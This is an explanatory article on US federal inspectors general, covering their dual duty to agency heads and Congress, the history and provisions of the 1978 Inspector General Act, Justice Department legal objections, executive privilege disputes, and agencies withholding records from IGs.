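# Divided loyalties of inspectors general: serving both the agency head and Congress

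## What an inspector general is and whom it answers to

An inspector general (IG) heads an office of inspector general (OIG), which audits and investigates the United States federal agency it is part of. The IG reports to the agency head, meaning the secretary, administrator or board in charge, and must also keep Congress informed of problems at the agency. This arrangement, called dual reporting, gives the IG two principals, meaning people or bodies the IG is supposed to serve.

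### What the office does

Most of an inspector general's work consists of audits, evaluations and investigations. *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, distinguishes them by scope. A performance audit usually covers a whole programme across several parts of an agency. An evaluation, which some offices call an inspection, covers a narrower subject, such as a single facility. An investigation concerns an individual employee, contractor or grantee suspected of misconduct, and it can end in prosecution or dismissal.

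The Department of Veterans Affairs' IG has looked at long waits for medical appointments in all of these ways. Auditors checked waiting times at several hospitals in one regional network. Inspectors reviewed access to care at a healthcare system in Alaska. Investigators examined whether staff at a medical centre in Salisbury, North Carolina, had manipulated recorded waits to meet scheduling targets.

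An IG can demand the agency's records, subpoena documents, put witnesses under oath and hire staff independently, but cannot order the agency to change anything. Glenn Fine, who was IG of the Justice Department from 2000 to 2011 and acting IG of the Defense Department from 2016 to 2020, has described relying on agency leaders and Congress to get his recommendations adopted. At Defense, he told Rawles (2024), in *Watchdogs Author Has No Regrets About Choosing Civil Service Over the NBA*, his office counted 1,298 open recommendations, and managers had already agreed to all but 50 of them. He took the list to the secretary, James Mattis, who told the heads of the armed services and civilian agencies to deal with it. In Goldsmith, Fine and Patja (2024), *What Does the Inspector General Do?*, he recalled that the FBI resisted some of his recommendations at Justice after the case of Robert Hanssen,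 an agent who had spied for Moscow for two decades. The bureau adopted them after Congress held a hearing and pressed it to act. These are one IG's recollections of his own successes, but they show that a recommendation has force when the agency head or Congress supports it.

### How many there are and who appoints them

As of July 2026 there were 70 statutory IGs, meaning IGs whose posts were created by act of Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president appoints 35 of them with the consent of the Senate, and agency heads appoint the other 35. Of the presidential appointees, 33 serve the cabinet departments and larger agencies, one serves the Central Intelligence Agency, and one serves the intelligence community as a whole. Of those appointed by agency heads, 30 work in what the law calls designated federal entities, mostly smaller bodies such as the National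 Science Foundation and the Legal Services Corporation, and five work in legislative branch agencies such as the Library of Congress. The count excludes the IGs of the army, navy and air force. They come from a much older tradition and work under the direct authority of a commander, so they do not face the problem of two principals in the same way.

Under either method, the law requires that an IG be chosen without regard to party, for integrity and ability in fields such as accounting, auditing and law. The methods differ in how much control they give the agency head. Only the president can remove an IG the president appointed, so a cabinet secretary supervises an IG he or she neither chose nor can dismiss. In a designated federal entity, the agency head appoints the IG and can remove them, although a board or commission needs a two-thirds majority of its members to do so. Whoever removes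 one of the 63 IGs under the general statute must send Congress written reasons 30 days beforehand. Congress apparently did not get that notice before the dismissals of January 2025, Fine told PBS NewsHour in *Trump's firing of independent watchdogs raises concerns about government fraud and ethics*.

### Why Congress wrote the office into law

The civilian IG took shape at the Department of Agriculture. In the early 1960s, congressional investigators found that the department had made fraudulent payments to Billie Sol Estes, a Texas businessman, and that its own auditors had missed them. According to *Balancing Independence and Positive Engagement* (Johnson, Newcomer and Allison 2015), Secretary of Agriculture Orville Freeman then used his administrative authority to create an IG who reported directly to him and oversaw both audit and investigation. USDA's official description, *Office of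 Inspector General*, dates the office to 1962 and calls it the first civilian one in the federal government, although Congress had given the State Department an "inspector general and comptroller" in 1959.

By most accounts the Agriculture office did its job well, but Secretary Earl Butz abolished the IG's post and reorganised the audit and investigation divisions. Johnson and colleagues date this to soon after Butz took office "in 1969", but he did not become secretary until December 1971. A better date is 1974. *Inspector General Access to Information* (2015), testimony by Paul Light, a New York University scholar who had written a history of the IGs, quotes a Senate committee that reviewed the episode in 1978 as saying the office lasted from 1962 to 1974.

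Butz broke no rule, because a previous secretary had created the post by administrative decision and he could end it the same way. No statute entitled Congress to the IG's findings or to an explanation of why the IG had gone. Anyone in the post had to investigate the department knowing that its head could close the office, however good the work was.

Meanwhile L. H. Fountain, a North Carolina Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee, was pressing for IGs. *The 25th Anniversary of the Inspector General Act of 1978* (Gianni, 2003) reports that in 1974 the subcommittee found that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) had no effective process for investigating fraud in its programmes. Fountain complained that federal audit offices were scattered and short of staff, and that the officials who ran the programmes could hire and fire the people investigating them. Congress gave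 HEW an IG by statute in 1976 and the new Department of Energy one in 1977. After a scandal at the General Services Administration, the government's property and purchasing agency, Congress extended the model to 12 departments and agencies through the Inspector General Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed on 12 October 1978.

Carter's administration had opposed the bill. Every department that stood to receive an IG sent witnesses against it, and the Justice Department had argued in 1977 that an officer with obligations to both branches would be unconstitutional. Light recounts that the only executive branch witness in favour was Joseph Califano, the secretary of HEW, who was also the only one with experience of a statutory IG on this model. Califano testified that his IG had caused the department no significant problems and that he kept asking the IG to do more.

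It is hard to establish how much the loss of the Agriculture IG influenced Congress. Johnson and colleagues say that Fountain learned from it, and *Statutory Offices of Inspector General* (Kaiser and Duffy, 1998), an anniversary review for Congress, cites Agriculture as the case that exposed the weakness of IGs created by administrative order. But the Senate committee, as quoted by Light, treated the Agriculture office as a success and used it to show that an IG improves auditing. The committee argued for independence on the more general ground that managers tend to protect their programmes, because news of waste reflects on them personally and reduces the programme's support in Congress, and so do not always report failings. It therefore wanted auditors whose responsibilities ran "directly to the agency head and ultimately to Congress".

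That reasoning and the Agriculture precedent both support establishing the office by statute and giving its findings a second recipient. The recent history of the US Agency for International Development suggests that this protection works. The Trump administration moved the agency's foreign aid funding to the State Department, but the agency's OIG has continued to operate and oversee the money, and Congress funded the office again for fiscal year 2026. The Congressional Research Service still describes the office's exact position as uncertain. Today, a secretary in Butz's position could reject an IG's advice, and the head of a designated federal entity could also dismiss the IG after notifying Congress, but neither could lawfully abolish the office.

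### The provisions that create two principals

The 1978 Act is now a chapter of title 5 of the United States Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. Under section 402, *Establishment and purpose of Offices of Inspector General*, one purpose of the office is to inform both the agency head and Congress about problems in the agency. The next three sections set out how it does this.

Under Section 403, each IG must "report to and be under the general supervision" of the agency head, or of the second-ranking officer if the head delegates the task. No other agency official may supervise the IG. The same section also removes most of a supervisor's usual powers. Neither the head nor the second-ranking officer may "prevent or prohibit" the IG from starting, carrying out or completing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena during one.

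In the U.S. Code, section 404 (*Duties and responsibilities*) requires an IG to keep the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about fraud and other serious problems, recommend corrections, and report on the progress of those corrections. A single sentence imposes this duty toward both principals and sets the same standard for each.

Section 405 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code provides two regular channels for an IG to report to Congress through the agency head. Twice a year the IG gives the head a report on the office's work, which the head must send to Congress within 30 days. When an IG learns of a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the IG must report it to the head immediately, and the head must send this report, known as a seven-day letter, to Congress within seven days. The head, whom both reports are most likely to embarrass, may attach comments but may not alter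 the reports.

IGs also communicate with Congress without going through the agency head. An IG who recommends a correction must send the document to both the head and the congressional committees with jurisdiction, and must post it on the OIG's website within three days of submitting the final version to the head, unless the law forbids disclosure. Section 404 also requires IGs to keep Congress informed through the formal reports "and otherwise". Kaiser and Duffy interpret "otherwise" as covering testimony at hearings and meetings with lawmakers and their staff. Much of the contact between IGs and Congress depends on this imprecise word.

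The agency head and Congress do not have equal powers over an IG. Jack Goldsmith, the Harvard law professor who interviewed Fine, remarked that IGs "don't report to Congress", while Fine said they report to both. Each has a point. The statute places the IG under the supervision of the agency head alone and gives Congress a right to information. Congress also cannot dismiss an IG, as Johnson and Newcomer (2019) note in *U.S. Inspectors General*. But it can summon an IG to a hearing, reviews the office's budget and can rewrite the law under which the IG works, so Johnson and Newcomer count both Congress and the agency's leadership as having legal authority over the IG.

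### What general supervision leaves out

Fine served under five attorneys general at the Justice Department and briefed them on how his office worked, since new arrivals did not always understand it. He told Rawles that one attorney general, in his first week, interrupted the briefing to ask whether he could tell everyone else in the building what to do, but not Fine. Fine, who does not name him, said yes, the Act required that. The attorney general stared at him, then agreed that if that was the law, the department would follow it.

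Fine calls the supervision "nominal". He told Goldsmith that the IG decides what to audit and investigate, how to write the reports and whom to hire. He used to ask agency leaders which reviews they would find useful but received only a few suggestions, because officials find it hard to invite an open audit of their own work. Without directing the IG's work, an agency head can still reject a recommendation, publish a reply or, where an IG has misbehaved, take the matter to the president, to Congress or to the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), the IGs' coordinating body.

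Fine's answer was slightly too simple for the Justice Department, although the attorney general's summary was correct for most agencies. When Congress brought Justice under the Act in 1988, it allowed the attorney general to halt an audit, investigation or subpoena to protect certain sensitive information, such as the details of a continuing criminal case or the identity of a confidential source, or to prevent significant harm to the national interest. Light points out that an attorney general who uses this power must notify the IG in writing, and the IG must forward the notice to Congress within 30 days. According to Kaiser and Duffy, the heads of the Defense and Treasury departments and of the Central Intelligence Agency hold similar powers.

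### Straddling the barbed-wire fence

IGs have long compared their position to straddling a barbed-wire fence, though the phrase has no known author. Light (2002) attributes "a barbed wire fence" to an unnamed IG in *Off With Their Heads*. Light (2004) writes in *When the Government Investigates Itself* that many IGs talked this way.

According to Light, the discomfort arises because IGs must be ready to take their findings to Congress and sometimes to the press, yet they also need their agencies to accept them as team players when audits turn up ordinary problems. Much of what they investigate is small fraud and waste at the lower levels of a department, which requires credibility with the people who work there. They must also investigate abuse in the secretary's own office, and doing that properly may make the lower-level work harder.

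In testimony to a House subcommittee in 2003, Gaston Gianni, the IG of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, took a more favorable view of the arrangement than colleagues who had compared it to barbed wire. He acknowledged that the Act had created an "inherent tension" between the branches and left IGs balancing the requests of "two masters", but he called this the beauty of the law. Gianni was speaking for the IGs as a group, on the Act's 25th anniversary, to the successors of the committee that had created them.

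## The legal conflict between the duty to the agency and the duty to Congress

Gianni saw merit in giving IGs two masters, but before the Act passed, the Justice Department had advised that the Constitution did not allow it. Its Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose legal opinions guide the executive branch, gave its reasons in *Inspector General Legislation*, a four-page memorandum of 21 February 1977. The memorandum dealt with H.R. 2819, a bill that Representatives Fountain and Jack Brooks had introduced three weeks earlier to create IGs in six departments and five other agencies. Congress passed a different version the next year, and the executive branch repeated parts of OLC's argument in 1989 and 2020.

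### OLC's objections to the 1977 bill

OLC first addressed the duty to keep Congress "fully and currently informed". The Justice Department had repeatedly maintained that continuous oversight of executive agencies is not a proper function of a legislature. On this view, Congress writes the laws and the executive carries them out, so a Congress that receives continual reports on an agency's problems has begun to run the agency. OLC did not press the point hard, and acknowledged that Congress had already passed numerous statutes with similar requirements, many still in force.

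OLC considered the IG's divided obligations a more serious problem. Under H.R. 2819, an IG supervised by the agency head would also send Congress reports that nobody in the executive branch had cleared, along with any further documents Congress requested. OLC held that one officer could not owe duties to both the agency head and Congress. Article II of the Constitution vests the executive power in the president, and the Supreme Court had held in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that this power includes general administrative control over the people who execute the laws. OLC took that control to cover whatever executive officials tell Congress. An IG who could write to Congress without clearance would be, in OLC's phrase, "neither fish nor fowl", an executive officer outside the president's control.

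The bill also threatened executive privilege, the president's claimed right to withhold certain executive branch information from Congress. An IG would have access to everything in the agency and would have to give Congress whatever it asked for, so Congress could obtain any agency document without the president having an opportunity to object. OLC was particularly concerned about criminal investigation files.

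Finally, OLC objected to a requirement that the president tell both houses of Congress why he had removed an IG. It regarded this as an improper restriction on a power that belonged to the president alone. OLC accepted that, under the 1935 decision *Humphrey's Executor*, Congress could protect some officials from dismissal, such as the members of regulatory commissions, but it considered an IG inside a department to be an ordinary subordinate.

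OLC thought Congress could save the bill only by making the IG clearly an executive officer responsible to the agency head. Congress could still demand reports on an agency's problems, but they would have to come from the agency head, who would control their contents. This would have ended the conflict by making the IG answerable only to the agency head. It would also have let the agency head rewrite an embarrassing audit before Congress saw it, possibly without Congress ever knowing.

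### What Congress changed and what it kept

Congress accepted part of this advice in the *Inspector General Act of 1978*. The table compares the bill, as OLC described it, with the law that Carter signed.

| H.R. 2819 (1977) | What OLC wanted | The Act as passed (1978) |
|---|---|---|
| The IG keeps both the agency head and Congress fully informed | An IG responsible to the agency head | The same duty to both |
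| The IG sends reports directly to Congress without clearance | Reports from the agency head, who controls the contents | The IG gives semiannual reports to the head, who forwards them within 30 days and may add comments |
| Congress hears of flagrant problems within seven days of their discovery | An exception for privileged material, or no such rule | The IG tells the head immediately, and the head forwards the report within seven days; the text does not mention privilege |
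| The IG supplies any further documents Congress requests | Protection for executive privilege | No equivalent provision |
| The president tells both houses why he removed an IG | No such rule | The same rule |
| The president appoints IGs without regard to party | OLC questioned whether this was valid | The same rule |

Congress conceded most on how the reports reach it. It also dropped the duty to hand over documents on request, which had been the greatest threat to privilege. But it gave agency heads no general control over the reports' contents and forbade them to stop an audit or investigation, which is hard to reconcile with OLC's demand that the agency head supervise the IG.

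Congress ignored the objections of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) on continuous oversight and on the removal rule, which OLC considered an intrusion on the president's power. Later Congresses made the removal rule stricter, requiring 30 days' notice in 2008 and a detailed justification in 2022, according to Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* (2025). So far, these requirements have not prevented a president from removing IGs. In September 2025 a district court found it "obvious" that President Trump had broken them when he dismissed IGs that January, but held that it could not reinstate the IGs.

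The Senate committee that rewrote the bill addressed privilege in its report, which the Justice Department's OLC quoted at length eleven years later in *Congressional Requests for Information from Inspectors General Concerning Open Criminal Investigations* (1989). The committee expected agency heads to forward IG reports "without alteration or deletion" in ordinary cases. Occasionally a report might contain material that the law barred anyone from disclosing, even to Congress. The agency head could remove it, but the committee expected the head to tell Congress what was missing and why. The committee took no position on how far the president's constitutional privilege extended and left the two branches to settle disputes case by case.

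The committee did not trust managers to report their own failings, so it wanted information that the agency had not filtered. Supporters of IGs can also cite *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), in which, as Just Security recalls, the Supreme Court said that a legislature cannot legislate "wisely or effectively" without information about the conditions it wants to change. This is a good answer to the complaint about continuous oversight, since an IG's report informs Congress about an agency without giving Congress any power to direct it. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about divided obligations, because *McGrain* upheld Congress's power to compel a private individual to testify, and giving an officer inside the executive branch a standing duty to inform Congress goes further than that.

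The Justice Department's Criminal Division was less worried than OLC. John Keeney, its acting head, told the Senate (1978) in June of that year that the division supported the idea of IGs and that its previous head had said so to a House subcommittee the summer before. Light's account, in which Califano was the only executive branch witness in favour, therefore needs some qualification. Keeney worried that a report to Congress might reveal an active investigation and spoil it. He was satisfied that the semiannual reports could be general enough to avoid this, and he left the constitutional question to OLC.

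### Open criminal investigations

Congressional committees sometimes want more than a summary. In 1989 the investigations committee of the President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency, a forerunner of CIGIE, asked OLC how an IG should respond when Congress requests confidential information about an open criminal investigation. OLC replied that the IG must refuse, except in extraordinary circumstances.

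OLC's opinion of 24 March 1989 first considered requests based on Congress's general oversight power. It accepted that Congress may examine how well the Inspector General Act and the criminal statutes work, and may look into fraud and waste in the executive branch, but thought that statistics or closed cases would usually be enough. It weighed this limited interest against several dangers. Members of Congress following an open case might influence the decision to prosecute, or appear to. Defence lawyers could learn how much evidence the government had. Disclosure could also expose informants, harm innocent people named in the files and prejudice a trial through publicity. Some of these dangers lessened once a case was closed, and the executive branch had sometimes briefed Congress about its decisions.

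OLC then concluded that the Act itself did not oblige an IG to disclose such material. The Act requires a "summary" of the matters an IG refers to prosecutors. To explain this requirement, the Senate committee had given the example of the Department of Housing and Urban Development, whose IG could report having referred 230 cases of fraud in a housing programme but should not name the suspects or describe them closely enough for readers to identify them.

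This reading fits the committee's words, and prosecutors have good reasons for keeping open cases confidential. OLC was less convincing about a clause, absent from the 1978 text but in the Act by 1989, under which nothing in the Act authorises anyone to withhold information from Congress. OLC quoted the clause without explaining how it fitted the conclusion. The two would be consistent if the Act neither requires disclosure nor authorises withholding, so that any right to refuse has to come from the Constitution. The IG's refusal would then depend on the strength of the president's claim to privilege, a question the Senate committee had left open.

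The opinion covers open criminal investigations. It does not give an agency head a general power to keep an audit from Congress, and it does not remove the duty to report serious problems.

### The pandemic IG and "presidential supervision"

A dispute over a new IG in 2020 revived OLC's claim that the president may supervise what executive officials tell Congress. The CARES Act, the $2.2 trillion relief law that President Trump signed on 27 March, created a Special Inspector General for Pandemic Recovery to oversee loans and investments by the Treasury. If another agency unreasonably refused this IG information, the IG had to tell Congress "without delay". Under the 1978 Act, an IG had to report such a refusal to the head of the IG's own agency, and Congress received a summary in the next semiannual report.

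Trump objected to the new rule in a signing statement, which a president may issue when signing a bill to explain how he will interpret it. According to the White House's *Statement by the President*, his administration would not treat the provision as letting the IG report to Congress without "presidential supervision". He based this on the president's constitutional duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. The statement did not define supervision. If supervision included the power to stop a report, a president could suppress a complaint that his own administration was hiding records.

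Just Security describes the statement as applying to the IG's communications about misconduct as well as obstruction, but the statement's wording is narrower. Trump objected to reports about refused requests, but the constitutional argument would apply equally to an audit. Senator Chuck Grassley (2020), a Republican who helped write the CARES Act, told the president in April that the statement could damage the ability of IGs generally to communicate independently with Congress.

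A signing statement does not change the law, so the IG still had a statutory duty to report. Government Executive's *Trump Objects to Pandemic Spending Oversight* (2020) cites an expert who said that such statements do little by themselves. But anyone who took the job knew that the president, who could dismiss the IG, regarded an unsupervised report as improper.

### A committee asks for a privileged memo

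Suppose a department's lawyers warn the secretary in a confidential memo that a planned grant programme is probably unlawful, and the secretary goes ahead anyway. The OIG's auditors obtain the memo, and the IG publishes a critical report. A House committee then asks the IG for the memo itself, but the department says it is privileged.

In *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General*, Andrew McCanse Wright points out that in a dispute like this one, the department has lost physical control of the memo (Wright 2019). The IG could leak it or give it to the committee over the secretary's objection, whatever the law says about who may claim privilege. Wright calls this risk "functional rather than legal".

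He also describes two legal risks. If the IG's report quotes the memo, the department may have waived privilege over some of the material. How much it loses depends on the kind of privilege. Disclosing a lawyer's advice generally waives privilege for other communications on the same subject, while the executive branch holds that disclosing part of an internal deliberation waives it only for that part. Even where privilege survives, a court may decide that Congress's need for the memo outweighs it.

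A court did so in the case of Operation Fast and Furious, a mismanaged federal investigation of gun trafficking near the Mexican border. The Justice Department gave its IG full access to its records but refused some of them to a House committee, and President Obama claimed privilege. Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled for the committee. She reasoned that the IG's public report had already disclosed so much that releasing records on the same matters would do little further harm, though she did not find that the department had given up its privilege. Wright fears that the ruling penalised the department for cooperating with its IG and that other agencies may respond by holding records back. In the example, the committee would have a better case if the IG's report had described the memo than if it had never mentioned it.

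Huppee (2023), in *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General—the Middle-Men*, replies that the president keeps legal control of the memo after the IG receives it. Because an IG is an executive officer, the president may order the IG not to release it and may dismiss one who disobeys. Huppee reports that participants in the 1977 hearings on H.R. 2819 discussed almost this situation, in which an IG consults the agency head and the president, then writes back to Congress to refuse on the president's instructions.

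The two disagree less than Huppee suggests. She presents Wright as holding that the president's ability to protect confidential information is functional rather than legal, but her quotation omits the start of his sentence, "The first risk to". Wright was describing how the president might lose control of a document in practice. He also thinks it would be a problem for an IG to release privileged material without consulting the White House and the Justice Department.

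Some of Huppee's examples support her claim better than others. In one, the General Services Administration's IG was reviewing plans for a new FBI headquarters, and officials would not repeat what the president had said in meetings about it. In another, the Defense Department's IG cancelled interviews with White House medical staff because White House lawyers insisted on attending. In both cases the executive kept information from an IG, so neither shows who controls a document the IG already has. A more relevant example is a review of arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, during which the State Department told its IG that the department could forbid the disclosure of privileged information without a formal claim of privilege. The OIG negotiated to minimize the redactions. This is good evidence of what the department believed and what the OIG was prepared to accept, but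 no judge ruled on whether the department was right.

Huppee's argument matters in practice largely because the president can dismiss IGs. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held six to three that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Presidents could already dismiss the IGs they appoint without showing cause, so those IGs lose no protection, but Congress probably cannot now give them any, so their independence depends on the president's restraint.

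In practice the IG would probably refer the committee to the department. The Interior Department's OIG did this in 2013 and 2014, when the House Committee on Natural Resources subpoenaed documents that the department said were privileged. Mary Kendall, the deputy IG, testified that the privilege was the department's to assert. The department had long given her office privileged documents on the understanding that it could identify what was privileged before any release, and she expected to lose that access if she released them. Agencies were already refusing to give IGs records, and 47 IGs complained to Congress about this in 2014. The committee's chairman thought Kendall's position showed that the OIG was not independent. Kendall said her office was showing its independence by staying neutral in a constitutional dispute between the committee and the department.

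Her argument is persuasive about documents, because an IG who gave the committee the memo might win one dispute but find the department harder to investigate for years afterwards. The argument would not excuse an IG who kept quiet about what the memo revealed. The IG in the example can still report that the secretary went ahead with a programme despite serious legal doubts, and as Wright notes, an IG can often tell Congress about misconduct without revealing the contested material.

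If the committee then subpoenas the memo, an IG who refuses to hand it over risks being held in contempt of Congress. The department and the committee would normally negotiate, perhaps over a briefing or a redacted copy, and the president would formally claim privilege only if the talks failed. The committee could go to court, but a ruling might take months or years, so it will have to bargain with the department if it wants the memo soon.

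## Keeping the agency's trust without being captured

Mary Kendall declined to give a House committee the Interior Department's privileged documents in order to protect her office's future access to such documents. Most IGs have to consider this at times, since much of what they learn comes from the people they audit. But an IG who wants to stay on good terms with the agency may soften reports or avoid awkward subjects. Critics call such an IG captured, meaning that the IG has come to serve the interests of the agency being overseen.

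### What an IG needs from the agency

The law entitles an IG to the agency's records, but the IG still depends on officials to hand them over, and an incomplete set can mislead. Arthur Elkins, then IG of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said at a February 2015 hearing that he needed all the information on a case to be sure he was approaching the right people. *Inspectors General* (2015), the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's transcript of the hearing, also shows that an IG can do little about employees who refuse to talk. Elkins's investigators wanted a second interview with a senior EPA official accused of misconduct. The agency ordered him to cooperate, but he stalled while it processed his retirement papers, and he left without answering. Elkins said that employees have a duty to give an IG information unless they may face criminal charges, but that the Inspector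 General Act provides no way to enforce it.

An IG also depends on employees to volunteer things that no auditor would have known to ask about, which no subpoena can achieve.

Finally, the agency has to act on what the IG finds. Between 2007 and 2014 the IG of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the government's personnel files, issued three reports on the agency's weak computer security. The last found that more than half of its 21 systems had outdated security assessments. In 2015 intruders stole data on more than 21 million people, and the agency's director resigned. Better security might not have stopped them, but the agency had had years of warning. *Walking the Line* (2016), a study of IGs by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the civil service, recounts the breach and a case in which the Department of Veterans Affairs acted on an audit.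 Auditors there found that 27 per cent of the nearly 80,000 homeless veterans who called a helpline in one year had reached an answering machine. The department replaced the machine with a system that passes callers on to someone who can help.

IGs themselves think that good relations with their agencies affect whether their recommendations are carried out. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2004 survey in which 49 per cent of OIGs said that open communication with the agency's management mattered most, making it the most common answer.

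### How IGs build trust

The Partnership for Public Service and the consulting firm Grant Thornton interviewed 21 serving IGs, along with agency executives and congressional staff. Many of the IGs met with their agency's leaders on a regular schedule. David Montoya, at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, met with the secretary every month and the deputy secretary every other week. Daniel Levinson, at Health and Human Services, met with both every few weeks, often with senior staff present.

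These meetings help an IG avoid surprising the agency. Agency leaders usually learn of a critical report before the press does and have time to prepare a reply. One former agency leader asked IGs not to wait until late Friday to give notice of a report due out Monday morning. One IG agreed, explaining that the people embarrassed by a report are the ones who must make the changes.

OIGs also send drafts to the agency for comment. This catches factual errors, which can make staff less willing to cooperate. The Partnership for Public Service quotes one executive on the "vicious cycle" that followed a series of audits his agency considered badly flawed. Staff stopped cooperating, so the next audits had less information and came out worse. But inviting comments is different from negotiating. In the offices that Johnson and colleagues studied, nobody described bargaining over a critical report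 before its release, and one agency official complained that drafts arrived looking like final reports. An IG at a large department told the Partnership that he looks for a middle ground with managers on recommendations. That seems safe for remedies, since managers often know better what will work, but compromising on whether the problem exists would be a concession to the people under audit.

Most IGs keep out of policy decisions because an IG who helped to design a programme would later have to audit his or her own advice. Some therefore avoid senior staff meetings, while others attend but only listen or report on their own work.

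An IG can help an agency without joining its management. Robert Westbrooks, IG of the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, which insures private pensions, noticed that the corporation had not appointed a risk-management officer as required. He found that its leaders were hesitating because they had few good examples to follow. Instead of an audit report, he published a paper describing how three federal agencies and California's public pension fund had handled the job. Within two weeks the corporation had an acting chief risk officer. Westbrooks posts such advisories on the corporation's website and reports them to Congress, so Congress stays informed even when he uses this gentler method.

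### Six offices in 2014

The most detailed evidence on these relationships comes from a 2015 study by Johnson and colleagues, funded by the IBM Center for The Business of Government. In the summer of 2014 they interviewed six IGs, 21 members of the IGs' staffs, seven agency leaders and two congressional staff members. The president had appointed three of the IGs, and agency heads or boards had appointed the other three. Their offices ranged from fewer than 25 employees to several hundred. Most interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the researchers promised confidentiality to the interviewees and the agencies.

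Six of the ten IGs the researchers approached took part, and the researchers warn that these six cannot represent IGs in general. At one of the six agencies, no senior official agreed to talk. Confidentiality probably made people franker, but it also prevents anyone else from checking their accounts.

Five of the six IGs met with the agency head or deputy every two weeks or every month. None considered themselves full members of the leadership team, and four did not attend its staff meetings. One said agency leaders compared the IG to someone who is invited to every party but is "never the special guest". The IG's and agency's staffs tried to settle disputes at a low level before the IG raised them with the agency head. None of the six had sent a seven-day letter. One had drafted a letter, and the agency gave way after the IG informally consulted congressional contacts.

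An experienced IG said it is hard to judge how close to get to the agency. An IG who stays too aloof may not get information or may become irrelevant, but the closer an IG gets, "the greater the chance you'll be perceived as captured".

In four agencies, relations were good. Officials sometimes disagreed with the IG but found the office's work useful, and agency leaders met regularly to check progress on open recommendations. Some agencies appointed audit liaisons, employees who help auditors find information and explain the findings to managers. One OIG interviewee said a liaison needed to be "a window, not a door". Staff at one OIG had begun visiting field offices more often than under a previous IG, and found that employees now brought them problems because they expected fair treatment.

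Relations were strained in the other two agencies. At one, a senior official said "IG is a dirty word everywhere in the agency". Its leaders wanted more loyalty than the IG thought proper, and disliked the OIG's new reviews of how well programmes performed. One leader thought the IG should be "validating" that the agency was doing well and helping it deal with outsiders, including Congress. At the other agency, the general counsel regularly challenged the IG's authority, and its leaders believed they could withhold information that the IG considered essential. Both agencies had formal procedures for settling disputes, but interviewees said such procedures were rarely used or did little good.

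Johnson and colleagues conclude that IGs and agencies work well together when they agree on the IG's role, trust each other and respond promptly to each other's requests. This is plausible, but six cases cannot show which comes first. Trust may lead an agency to open its records, or an agency with little to hide may find it easy to offer both trust and access. Interviews are also a poor way to detect capture. All six IGs considered themselves independent, and the agency leaders agreed, but a captured IG and a contented agency head would probably have said the same.

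### "Are you my Inspector General?"

The secretary and acting IG of the new Department of Homeland Security had already disagreed over what an IG is for. Clark Kent Ervin, the acting IG, recalls in his 2006 book *Open Target* that Secretary Tom Ridge met him after a difficult congressional hearing. Ridge said, as Johnson and colleagues quote the book, "I got my head handed to me over this new report of yours," and then asked, "Are you my Inspector General?" Ridge explained that he had also had an IG as governor of Pennsylvania, but that IG had not constantly criticised and embarrassed the administration in public. Ervin replied that the secretary had identified the problem they were having.

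The book gives only Ervin's side of the conversation, and he was not a neutral witness, but Ridge's question was reasonable, since the law placed the IG under his general supervision. The law also required Ervin to keep Congress informed, so he did not work only for Ridge. According to Ervin, Ridge was generally reluctant to meet him or his staff, which made inquiries harder.

Interviewees in the 2014 study said that leaders from the private sector often shared Ridge's difficulty because they had never worked with an equivalent officer. A former agency leader told the Partnership for Public Service that the duty to Congress was a "huge problem" because a secretary cannot sit down with the IG as a team to find out what is going wrong when the IG may have to tell a committee about it. Many IGs answered that the duty protects their independence and sometimes gives agencies a reason to act on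 their findings. Both could be right, since the prospect of a hearing might push a manager to fix known problems sooner but also discourage them from mentioning problems that have not yet come to light.

### When agencies withhold records

On 5 August 2014, 47 of the 72 federal Inspectors General (2014) wrote to the congressional committees that oversee them to complain that agencies were denying them records. Their letter described three disputes in which agency lawyers had decided that some other law or privilege overrode the IG's right to "all records".

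At the Peace Corps, the dispute concerned reports of sexual assault. Congress passed a law in 2011 to protect volunteers after more than 100 of them said the agency had ignored allegations, blamed victims or mishandled their cases. Congress also gave the IG a large part in checking that the agency complied. The agency's general counsel then interpreted the law's confidentiality rules as forbidding it to give the IG full records of the assaults. Kathy Buller, the IG, eventually obtained an agreement that gave her office more of the information, though not all of it. She told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that this had taken two years of talks, two hearings, bad publicity and a hold on the nomination of the agency's director. Meanwhile, staff and volunteers had become unsure when they could or must report to her office, and that harm may outlast the legal dispute.

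The Chemical Safety Board, a small agency whose IG was Elkins, claimed attorney-client privilege and refused to give him documents. Elkins sent a seven-day letter in September 2013, which the board forwarded to Congress while still withholding the documents. The board largely complied only after the committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat both told it to in June 2014. Elkins then finished his investigation and found evidence that the board's chairman and two senior officials had broken federal records law by using private email for official business. Pressure from Congress got Elkins the access that the board had refused him, but it took most of a year.

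The dispute at the Justice Department affected more IGs because it led to a formal legal opinion. Until 2010 the department had given its IG grand jury material, wiretap recordings and credit information without objection. Then the FBI's general counsel decided that laws protecting those records might forbid this, and the bureau began reviewing files before releasing them. Michael Horowitz, who later became IG, said that neither the law nor his office's work had changed, although he did not accuse anyone of bad faith. The department's leaders let him have the records for three reviews because, they said, the reviews would help them. The federal Inspectors General objected that this made access depend on whether management found an audit useful.

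Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, had some sympathy for the agencies. He said Congress had ordered them to protect certain information without always making clear whether the order applied to IGs. An official who guessed wrong about grand jury secrecy could face punishment for contempt of court.

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) took up the question in *The Department of Justice Inspector General's Access to Information*, an opinion dated 20 July 2015. It concluded that officials could give the IG the protected material in most cases, but only where an exception in the law protecting it allowed this. Grand jury material, for instance, could go to the IG if a government lawyer decided that sharing it might help with the lawyer's own criminal enforcement duties. OLC reasoned that a general right to "all records" does not override specific limits on disclosure unless Congress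 clearly says so.

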